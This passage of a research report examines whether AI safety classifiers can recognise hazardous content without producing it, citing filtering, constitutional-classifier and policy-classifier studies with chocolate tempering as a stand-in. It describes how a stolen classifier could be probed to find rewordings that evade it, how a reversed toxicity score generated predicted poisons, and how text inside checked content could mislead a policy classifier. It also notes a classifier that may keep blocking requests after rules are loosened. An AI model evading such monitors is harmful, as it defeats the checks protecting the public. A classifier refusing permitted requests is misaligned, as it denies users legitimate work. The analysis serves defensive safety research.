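r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the probability that the model would have written the answer before training, π is the probability after training, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores high if training has made it more likely. It seems that a model scored this way would have to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them.

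Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Call the model a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ above every incorrect one. Such a verifier can exist even when

π(correct | x) ≤ π₀(correct | x) · e^(δ/β)

where the probabilities are those of writing any correct answer. Suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct trip, and e^(δ/β) is 10. After training, the chance can still be as low as one in 100 million or less. The model tells right from wrong every time and will practically never write a right answer, because the score registers how much a probability has changed and ignores how small it is.

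This refutes the first claim as a general law, but it is less help in avoiding hazardous examples, because the training set consisted of correct trips paired with incorrect ones. A laboratory protocol also can't be checked by tracing it with a finger, as a trip can, because knowing whether it works requires the relevant facts or an experiment.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) draws this distinction between computational gaps, as in the network puzzle, and factual gaps, where a model can recognise a fact but not recall it. It also describes an aesthetic gap between recognising and producing, as when a reader can recognise great prose but not write it. Judging a recipe's temperatures falls mostly under the factual kind.

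To compare recognising a correct answer with producing one, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and wrote ten sentences stating each fact in different words. They trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on those sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right. Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to produce them. With too few passes, a model could judge well above chance while getting almost no answers right itself. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

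So a model needs less exposure to a fact to judge it than to produce it, but it needs some. Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked commercial models from Google and OpenAI about closing values of a stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers going back to 2002. When there was very little about an event on the web, as with old lottery draws, the models could neither supply the answer nor recognise it. A model that has seen nothing about the right temperatures for chocolate presumably can't tell them from wrong ones either.

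In principle, a developer could aim for the stage at which a model can judge dangerous answers but can't yet write them. Davidson and colleagues found that the usual training curve doesn't show when that stage begins or ends. The developer would have to keep testing whether the model could write dangerous answers by asking it to.

Other evidence suggests that the ability to judge answers rises with the ability to produce them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. Judging ability rose linearly with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on easy problems extra solving ability stopped making a difference. The judges wrote out their reasoning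 before giving a verdict. When they wrongly rejected a solution, that reasoning sometimes contained a mistake in solving the problem, as one would expect if they checked solutions by solving the problem themselves. Strong models' mistakes were also harder to catch than weak models'.

The first claim is therefore partly true for a recogniser that judges whether instructions would work, especially if a capable model wrote them and the subject is hard. None of this evidence supports the claim for a recogniser that only has to notice an attempt.

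### What the chemical-weapons classifiers add

Two results in the appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* seem to bear on the question directly. Both are weaker evidence than they look.

The false-positive rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA exam and 1.50% on the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes and found that larger ones generally produced fewer false positives. They conclude that the small ones lacked the understanding of chemistry that the hard questions require.

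That finding is about expertise, but the questions were harmless. To avoid flagging them, a classifier has to recognise advanced chemistry as ordinary, which a chemistry degree would teach. The result doesn't suggest that knowing how to make a weapon would have helped, but it doesn't rule that out, because a larger model has usually absorbed more of everything in its pretraining text, including hazardous material. Sharma and colleagues also compared the sizes at a setting where each classifier caught only 20% of attacks. A company would need to catch far more, and larger classifiers might not reduce mistakes on hard chemistry as clearly at that level. A better test would compare classifiers of the same size that differ only in their hazardous knowledge, and models whose developers filtered their training data come closer to allowing that comparison.

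The other result is that starting from a helpful-only model made a worse classifier than starting from one with pretraining only. Both starting models were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they were pretrained on the same text and presumably encoded much the same chemistry. Helpful-only training mostly changes what a model will write. The comparison shows that making a model more likely to write hazardous content doesn't make it better at recognising such content, but it doesn't test whether recognition requires the knowledge needed to produce it.

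Even the finding about willingness needs some care. The helpful-only version went through ordinary safety training before the further training, so its poor performance may partly result from the safety training.

### When a recogniser does become a producer

The best-known case of people turning a recogniser into a producer comes from drug discovery. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used software that proposes new molecules and scores them. Part of the score came from a toxicity predictor, which steered the search away from poisons. When an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to talk about misuse, the company's researchers reversed that part of the score so that it rewarded toxicity. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 highly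 toxic molecules within hours.

The software predicted that the molecules were "highly toxic", but the company did not make or test any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not whether the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted. The list also included known chemical-warfare agents, which suggests that the predictions had some validity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues published the work as a warning, without the details needed to repeat it, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they later briefed the White House science office.

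The predictor couldn't propose anything by itself. It became dangerous because it was combined with a program that generated candidates, and because it predicted a real-world effect. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a wider trend in which biological models increasingly predict results that scientists used to get by trial and error in the laboratory. A good predictor makes a search much easier because trial and error takes most of the effort.

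How much a recogniser helps depends on how rare success is and how often the recogniser is wrong. Suppose someone wants to temper chocolate and knows only that the method uses three temperatures. A computer picks sets of three at random, and 1 set in 10,000 works (an invented figure). With a recogniser that never errs, the search takes 10,000 tries on average, or about 17 minutes at ten tries a second. The cook then has a working recipe without having known any of the temperatures, so the second claim is true in this case.

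Real recognisers make mistakes. Let p be the share of candidates that work, a the share of working candidates that the recogniser accepts, and f the share of useless candidates that it accepts. Then the share of accepted candidates that work is

a·p / (a·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 100 of a million candidates work, and a recogniser accepts 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will accept 95 candidates that work and 9,999 that don't, so under 1% of the 10,094 it accepts will work. The cook would have to make about 106 of the accepted recipes, on average, to find a good one.

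| Useless candidates accepted | Accepted candidates that work | Kitchen trials per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 106 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 2 |
| none | 100% | 1 |

The recogniser in the first row still helps, because it reduces the number of kitchen trials the cook needs from 10,000 to 106. Whether 106 is a small number depends on how hard each trial is to run. A patient cook could get through a hundred bars of chocolate. A lone amateur could hardly run that many dangerous experiments, but a government laboratory might, and it would benefit from needing fewer.

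Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of filtering helps in mathematics and general knowledge. They had Google's Gemma 2 models write 64 solutions to each problem, then had another model discard those it judged wrong. The accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models shrank by about 76% when the same judge filtered both models' solutions. A recogniser can thus make up for much of what a weaker producer lacks. Filtering did little for strong producers, whose mistakes the judges tended to miss, or for very easy or very hard problems. Dangerous instructions that almost no model gets right would be among the very hard problems.

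The arithmetic above assumes random guessing, but a graded score makes a search far faster. A lock with four ten-digit dials takes up to 10,000 tries if it only opens or stays shut, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. The toxicity predictor gave a graded score, so the software could improve its proposals step by step. But a search for high scores will also find candidates that the recogniser overrates. The accepted candidates may then be worse than the table implies, and running the same recogniser again won't reveal the errors.

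### Which recognisers are dangerous to hold

If the cook uses a blocking classifier that flags 95% of texts that try to explain tempering, whether their temperatures are right or wrong, then a and f are both 95%. The formula gives back p, so 1 accepted recipe in 10,000 works, as before. The cook has learned only that the recipes are about tempering. A classifier that ignores whether instructions are correct can work without much of the knowledge a producer needs, but for the same reason it is nearly useless for finding instructions that work.

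If most of a classifier's harmful training examples were accurate, it might learn to score accurate recipes slightly higher than inaccurate ones, much as Davidson and colleagues' models learned to recognise a cure before they could name it. A developer could check this safely by building a classifier for a harmless subject and comparing its scores for correct and subtly wrong recipes. If the scores differed, that would be another argument for training on deliberately incorrect answers.

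A thief would get more than the classifier's verdicts, however. Both classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built are still language models, and the output classifier's training included predicting the text of harmful answers. Someone who stole either one could try to make it write such answers directly instead of using its verdicts to search for them. The result would depend on what the model knew before classifier training and what it learned from the examples.

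| Recogniser | Use in a search for something that works | Ability to write instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple topic classifier that outputs only a score | Little or none | None |
| Linear probe | Little or none | None without the chatbot it reads |
| Classifier fine-tuned from a language model | Little, unless it has learned to favour correct answers | Depends on what the model knows |
| Grader with a checklist of correct points | High | The checklist is already a partial answer |
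| Predictor of a physical effect | High, above all with a graded score | None without a program that proposes candidates |

Access to a simple topic classifier wouldn't show anyone how to make a weapon, but the classifier is still worth guarding. An attacker with a private copy can test rewordings against it until one gets through, and the company will see none of the failed attempts.

Graders and effect predictors need stricter control, even when they were built for safety. King's College London reports that Urbina and colleagues recommend letting the public use drug-discovery models through an online interface and sharing the code and data only on request. The owner can then limit the number of queries and notice someone who sends 10,000 variations of the same recipe. The owner of a blocking classifier can go further and return only a refusal, without a score that someone could use to guide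 a search.

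## What models trained without hazardous knowledge can still recognise

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict text from many millions of documents. Training-data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining. Developers usually do this so that the model can't give dangerous help even if someone removes its refusals. Researchers can also use filtered models to test whether a model can recognise a hazard without knowing how to produce it. If it can, a developer could build a classifier on a filtered model, and anyone who stole it would gain little.

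The cleanest test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with the hazardous documents and one without, and compare how well they flag hazardous text. Researchers have come close to this with toxic language, such as insults and threats. In biology, they have trained such pairs of models but mostly tested abilities other than flagging hazardous text.

### Filtering out toxic language

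In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small by today's standards. Before training some of them, they scored every document in the training data with Perspective, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and removed those above a threshold. They then measured how often each model wrote something toxic and, after fine-tuning it on labelled toxic and harmless text, how well it identified new examples.

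The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4, a public collection of web pages.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 97.7% | −0.7% | no change |
| Middle | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Strictest | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Reversed (removes the least toxic text) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic writing and lowered the identification score by 5%, a figure that somewhat understates the loss in recognition. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50 out of 100. The average fell from about 89 to 84, which is roughly 12% of the original margin above guessing.

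The loss also varied by dataset. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the strictest filter lowered the score by about one point. On the last round of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The DynaHate result is more worrying for a safety team because attackers also write to fool classifiers.

The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and a model might identify toxicity less well simply because it was trained on less text. But when Longpre and colleagues removed 54% of C4 for being badly written, identification improved by 1.8%, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Small differences in these results mean little, since two scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4 differ by almost two points on one of the test sets.

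In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse experiment. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to C4 in increasing amounts, up to a quarter of the mixture, and trained two one-billion-parameter models on each mixture. They then asked the models whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, giving four worked examples in the prompt. The answers improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose.

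They also trained a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on the model trained with the most 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the model trained only on C4 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The C4 model had evidently learned most of what an average probe needs. The difference was larger among the best heads, as the model trained on 4chan had more heads that were very good at detecting toxicity.

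Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples of a concept stores it on top of other concepts. They measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the direction in the model's activations that represents concept i, scaled to length 1. If the directions for "toxic" and "about football" have a dot product of 0.8, a signal for football also registers as a signal for toxicity 80% as strong, and a probe will tend to flag harmless football talk. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions to store them in, the rarest concept became less entangled as examples of it were added. If the same happens with weapons, a classifier built on a filtered model, which has seen few examples of them, might produce more false alarms as well as more misses.

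The same study also gives a reason to keep toxic text in the pretraining data. A model pretrained with 10% 4chan text initially wrote more toxic text than the clean model. After the researchers weakly pushed its activations away from the toxic direction, its toxicity score was 16 out of 100, compared with 36 for the clean model after the same treatment. Toxicity was easier to suppress in the model trained on 4chan text because the researchers could locate the concept.

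Neither experiment shows that a classifier can do without harmful examples. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled toxic text, and Li and colleagues trained their probes on about 7,000 labelled statements. The test with four examples in the prompt comes closest to showing it. C4 also contains toxic language, so even the cleanest training data included some.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

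*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough biology experiment. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same amount of text, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves. In one version of the test, the prompt listed all four answers. In the other, the researchers gave the model each answer separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability.

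| Model | Four answers together | Each answer separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strictly filtered | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when it couldn't compare the answers. Its 35% on the version where it could compare them may partly reflect test-taking tricks, such as always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46% on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues probably remain.

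In these tests, a model has to pick the correct fact, which is closer to judging content than to producing it. The filtered models had lost much of their ability to tell correct claims about biology from incorrect ones. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models couldn't recognise facts they had rarely encountered. But O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise an attempt to give dangerous help, which is most of what a blocking classifier has to do.

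Another of their experiments comes closer. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so they could use hazardous material they had never learned.

A classifier is always given the suspicious text, so the relevant results are those where the model was given the text too. A model that can find the answer to an expert's question in an unfamiliar abstract can probably also tell what the abstract is about. It would have more trouble with disguised text, such as the recipe for "the brown paste", because it would have to supply the missing fact itself. The performance of Longpre and colleagues' models also fell most on text written to deceive.

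The open-book result also means that anyone who steals a filtered classifier and has a dangerous document can use the model to help them understand it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, could prevent this. But that training needs harmful examples, and a model that can't process a text would presumably classify it poorly.

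A more direct measurement exists for models that read DNA instead of English. Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants and animals. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Evo 2's activations could still predict virulence about as well as a model trained without such filtering.

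The model can still recognise virulence without hazardous training data, but a classifier builder needs a different kind of recognition. Like the drug company's toxicity predictor, the probe predicts a physical effect, and it has to learn from sequences whose virulence somebody has measured. The result is mainly a warning that leaving out hazardous data may not remove the capability.

### How easily the knowledge comes back

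A developer who turns a filtered model into a classifier by training it on harmful answers could put back some of what the filter took out. *DETER* (2026) suggests how little text this might take, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That is about the length of a short novel, and a classifier's training set could easily contain more.

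O'Brien and colleagues found far more resistance to relearning, which their filtered models still showed after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers. The sizes, subjects and measures differ. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts words, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it knew particular facts. Perhaps a filtered model quickly picks up a field's vocabulary and style but learns its facts slowly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, it would suit a classifier, which needs the vocabulary more than the facts.

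In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite threat-related papers with wrong facts, then trained filtered models on the results, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. Instead, the models' scores on the biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess. The method failed as a safeguard, but the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train a classifier on deliberately incorrect answers.

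### From toxic language to technical hazards

Li and colleagues, among others, had speculated that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities, such as a tendency to write abusively, which require no precise facts. They think it is not true of scientific knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents.

Their own filter supports the second half of that claim. It removed 8 to 9% of documents and reduced one of the two biology scores to the level of guessing. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, removing 14% of C4 reduced toxic writing by only about a quarter. Toxic language is spread thinly across the web, so a filter leaves plenty for a model to learn from.

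A model trained without weapons documents will still have been trained on textbooks, news reports and safety rules, which may be enough for it to recognise hazardous subjects. But a strict filter removes some of those too. O'Brien and colleagues' list of suspicious terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and any two listed terms were enough to remove a document. A model trained on data filtered this way could lack knowledge of both harmless and dangerous virology, and might flag both.

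*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduces performance on the removed subject more as models get larger. If recognition follows the same pattern, a large classifier may lose more than the small losses in the toxicity experiments suggest.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a language model that never read about biological weapons or cyberattacks can recognise a request for help with them, or an answer that gives it. For cyber, there doesn't even seem to be a suitable pair of models to compare, one trained with such material and one without. O'Brien and colleagues used documents on offensive security only as examples of text to keep.

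The biology test would be fairly easy to run, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their models. A researcher could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same labelled requests, then compare their detection rates at the same false-positive rate, separately for plainly worded and disguised requests. Giving the models a written policy instead would probably work less well, because although their pretraining included some instruction-following text, they did not get the separate fine-tuning that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. If the filtered version did nearly as well on both kinds of request, a developer would have good reason to build classifiers from filtered models. If it did worse only on disguised requests, that would suggest using a filtered model as the first stage and a more knowledgeable one as the second.

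### Filters are hazard classifiers too

Filtering training data already requires a hazard classifier to decide which documents to remove. O'Brien and colleagues began with 15,231 published papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. A language model picked out technical terms, and the researchers kept a term only if the threat papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers. The resulting blocklist of 6,178 terms caught 98% of threat-related documents in a test, but over 40% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

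The researchers built the blocklist from existing papers, so they didn't have to generate hazardous text for it. They trained the second filter, a small language model that rechecked the flagged documents, partly on machine-written text. They worried that a model trained only on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of text, so they had another model rewrite each threat paper as a lecture, an exam and an article.

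Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared a wider range of methods in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They built several detectors to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

The fine-tuned classifier is a small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, as Sharma and colleagues describe. The prompted classifier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy in its prompt, and it needs no harmful examples.

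FastText is much simpler and needs much less compute. It learns a short list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then averages them over a document and uses the average to classify it. It ignores word order beyond those pairs and needs labelled harmful text for training.

Holdout loss uses a second model, called a canary, that specialises in harmful documents. The canary either trains on such documents or is a helpful-only model with some of them in its prompt. One way to write the score is

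score(d) = ln PPL_base(d) − ln PPL_canary(d)

PPL is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step. If an ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on a tempering recipe and a canary that specialises in tempering has 8, the score is ln 20 − ln 8, or about 0.9. On a history of chocolate, where the canary has no advantage, both perplexities might be near 20 and the score near 0.

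The last method, named-entity matching, requires only a list of names that call for caution. For chocolate, the list might contain the brands of thermometer that professionals use for tempering. A program counts the matches and divides by the number of words in the document, so six matches in 300 words give a density of 2%. This method requires the fewest resources and uses no harmful text, though a good list would show an attacker what to look up. It can't distinguish a recipe from a news story that mentions the same names, and it misses any text that avoids them.

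Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared the methods by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the harmful share of everything flagged:

F1 = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Method | Needs harmful examples? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | No | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Yes | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Yes | Lower |
| FastText | Yes | Lower |
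| Named entities | No, only a list | Not scored, because it covers only some hazards |

The result for holdout loss bears on whether a model must be able to produce hazardous text to recognise it. The canary detects harmful text by predicting it well, an ability a model also needs to write it. This was the most dangerous way to build a detector, yet it was less accurate than giving a model written rules or training a much smaller model to label text.

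The test depended on hazardous text. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering school and university science questions. A detector could do well by relying on differences in subject, or even in the two versions' writing styles, without being able to separate dangerous biology from harmless work on the same organism.

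A high F1 on such a test is also weak evidence of how well a detector will work on real web text, where harmful documents are rare. A detector that catches 96% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 if the two kinds are equally common. If only one document in 1,000 is harmful, its F1 falls to about 0.05.

When Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered real pretraining data, the top two methods did not keep their earlier ranking. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all the data would have cost too much, so they used the fine-tuned classifier, alone or combined with another method. Filtering with the classifier alone lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its lead over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. Adding named entities brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier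 as a second step removed the benefit, and the model scored slightly higher on WMDP than with no filtering.

The paper gives two possible explanations for why the extra step improved the test score but made the filter worse. Real documents may differ too much from the machine-written test documents, or a short prompt may define harmful content less well than labelled examples do. The first would be evidence against using generated test sets and the second against using written rules, but the experiment can't show which is right. Either way, a company that relied on the test score would have generated hazardous text to compute it, then added a step that made its filter worse.

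## Classifiers that follow written policies and experts' warning signs

Classifiers that read a written policy let a builder avoid making harmful training examples. Anthropic used one, a prompted general-purpose model, to filter pretraining data. OpenAI has trained models specifically to apply written policies, and its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two that anyone can download.

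### From a policy to a label

The user gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and a text to check. The model writes out its reasoning and then returns a label, such as 1 if the text breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A classifier trained on labelled examples isn't given the policy and learns the rules only from the labels. Changing those rules requires new examples and retraining, while a user of gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy.

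OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts. For the rule against tempering chocolate, they might read:

- Instructions: Return 1 if the text breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't.
- Definitions: Tempering is heating and cooling chocolate so that it sets hard and glossy.
- Criteria: Asking for a tempering method or giving one breaks the policy. Melting chocolate for a cake or discussing its history doesn't.
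- Examples: "How do I get a shiny bar?" is 1. "How do I melt chocolate for brownies?" is 0.

OpenAI suggests including four to six examples close to the boundary. These reintroduce a little hazardous text, but an expert can write a few short requests by hand.

In OpenAI's early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, worked best. The model can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens and can apply several at once, though adding policies slightly reduces accuracy. OpenAI also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and to have a person review ambiguous cases.

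OpenAI first built an internal version called Safety Reasoner. The company trained it on policies and content that human experts had labelled, and rewarded it when its label matched theirs. This reinforced reasoning that led to correct labels. Because the model learned to apply rules in general, it should be able to apply a policy that was not in its training data, even one about a hazard for which nobody has written examples.

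gpt-oss-safeguard is the open version of this approach, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the extra training used no additional data on biology or cybersecurity. For those two subjects, OpenAI turned a general model into a policy reader without adding hazardous examples. The policy reader still depends on whatever the gpt-oss models had already learned about biology and computer security.

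OpenAI rewarded the model based on its labels and did not directly reward or penalize its reasoning. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content or misstate the policy. A reviewer can therefore use the reasoning to look for badly worded rules, but can't rely on it as a record of how the model chose its label.

The reasoning may also be hazardous. To explain why a recipe for "the brown paste" breaks the chocolate rule, the model might name the process and confirm that the temperatures are right. A company that stores such explanations would accumulate annotated hazardous text and would have to protect its logs as carefully as a training set.

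### How well models apply a policy they are given

OpenAI's internal test gives a model several policies at once and counts its answer for a text as correct only if it judges the text correctly under every policy. OpenAI also tested on two public datasets of ordinary moderation data, scored by F1.

| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
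| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the model's accuracy under a single policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model is right under all of its policies. If each text came with ten policies (an invented number) and the model's errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean the model was right about 93% of the time under each policy. For gpt-oss-120b, without the special training, the figure would be 89%.

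OpenAI doesn't report separate results for weapons or cyberattacks. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. In its user guide, OpenAI gives the number as only thousands. Biological weapons are presumably a complex risk, so OpenAI's advice would favour training on labelled examples, which are especially dangerous to make for this subject.

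*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy reader of the same name, built at Capital One, an American bank. The paper compares gpt-oss-safeguard with newer and older classifiers on five public safety tests and a sixth test with policies from 20 categories kept out of AdaGuard's training.

| Model | Public tests (average F1) | New policies (F1) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
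| LlamaGuard 3, fixed categories | 74.8% | 73.7% | 0.8 |
| WildGuard, fixed categories | 78.9% | 77.5% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.7% | 85.9% | 17.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 91.2% | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 82.8% | 77.7% | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 90.6% | 88.8% | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard | 90.8% | 88.2% | 7.5 |

The models that read a written policy clearly beat the two classifiers with fixed categories. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning, because those two classifiers are smaller, older models that weren't trained on these policies. OpenAI's training in applying policies improved gpt-oss-20b by less than a point on the new policies, and Google's Gemma 4 did better without such training. Choosing a good general model may matter more than this training.

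gpt-oss-safeguard performed worse and ran more slowly when it reasoned more. It may sometimes have hit an output limit before reaching a verdict, since OpenAI advises users not to cap output length. AdaGuard predicts which policies are hard to apply to a given text and reasons only about those. On the new policies, it scored the same as when it reasoned about every policy, and took about two-thirds as long.

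To train AdaGuard, Kazemi Rad and colleagues took texts from public safety datasets and had language models write policies, verdicts and reasoning to go with them. A builder can apparently use existing harmful text to train a classifier that follows written policies well, which satisfies the second reading of "without generating hazardous examples".

Real policies have exceptions and conditions, which models handle less well. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. Each model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and 35.3% when some rules modified others. When the policy was also rewritten in made-up terms that the model had to learn from the prompt, its score fell to 12.9%.

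A blocking classifier has an easier task, since it only has to detect whether a text breaks any rule. With around 20 rules in a policy, a model that is right about each rule 97% of the time would identify the exact set of broken rules in only about 54% of cases. The drop from 35.3% to 12.9% still matters for hazardous subjects because it suggests that models rely heavily on prior knowledge of the concepts in a policy. A weapons policy might be nearly as unfamiliar as the invented ones to a model trained without any weapons documents.

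Some classifiers that are given a written policy also don't follow it closely. *LPG* (2026) tested this with texts that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy so that the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to the new verdict 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to follow written policies, switched only 36% of the time. It seems to have judged texts partly by what it had learned to flag in training. This might help it catch a hazard that the policy's author forgot, but if a company loosened its rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026, the classifier might keep blocking requests that the new rules allow.

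A classifier that follows a written policy takes instructions in plain language, so instructions inside the text it is checking could mislead it. OpenAI tested whether user messages could make its models disobey their operator. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The models were acting as chatbots, so these figures may not carry over to classification, but a builder would want to repeat the test with the model working as a classifier.

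### The comparison on chemical weapons

*Constitutional Classifiers* directly compares prompted classifiers with trained ones. Sharma and colleagues set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier in three ways. One version received only instructions (zero-shot prompting), one reasoned before giving its verdict, and one received instructions and 32 labelled examples.

The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the three. They also added the fewest refusals on ordinary traffic and used the least compute, partly because Sharma and colleagues built them on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reasoning version wrote an average of 233 tokens about each input and 250 about each output, which together equal about 80% of the length of the chatbot's answer.

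The version with 32 examples still relied on generated hazardous text, because the examples came from the trained classifiers' synthetic data. Sharma and colleagues chose texts that the zero-shot version had misjudged, discarded any over 1,000 tokens and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Performance generally improved as they added examples, but every example makes the prompt longer. A builder without a helpful-only model could ask experts to write 16 harmful requests, though those might help less than examples picked from a large pool of texts the model had misjudged.

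The result is weaker evidence against written policies than it first appears. The zero-shot prompts contain only general instructions, like those given to the trained input classifier. They leave out the long lists of forbidden and permitted topics that shaped the trained classifiers' data, so the test compared a short, vague rule with training based on a detailed policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model that wasn't specifically trained to apply policies. A fairer test would give the full policy to a current model trained to apply policies and run it against the same attacks.

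Chen, Tucker and colleagues found the reverse, with their prompted classifier slightly ahead of the trained one. One likely reason is that nobody was trying to fool their detectors, whereas Sharma and colleagues tested theirs against thousands of disguised requests. When a new disguise appears, a builder can add examples of it to the training data. Editing a written policy is much quicker than retraining, but the policy's author can only describe the disguise and hope that the model recognises it.

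Trained classifiers also need far less compute now that Cunningham and colleagues have put a linear probe in front of them. A reasoning model that takes several seconds per text is impractical by comparison for screening all of a chatbot's traffic.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

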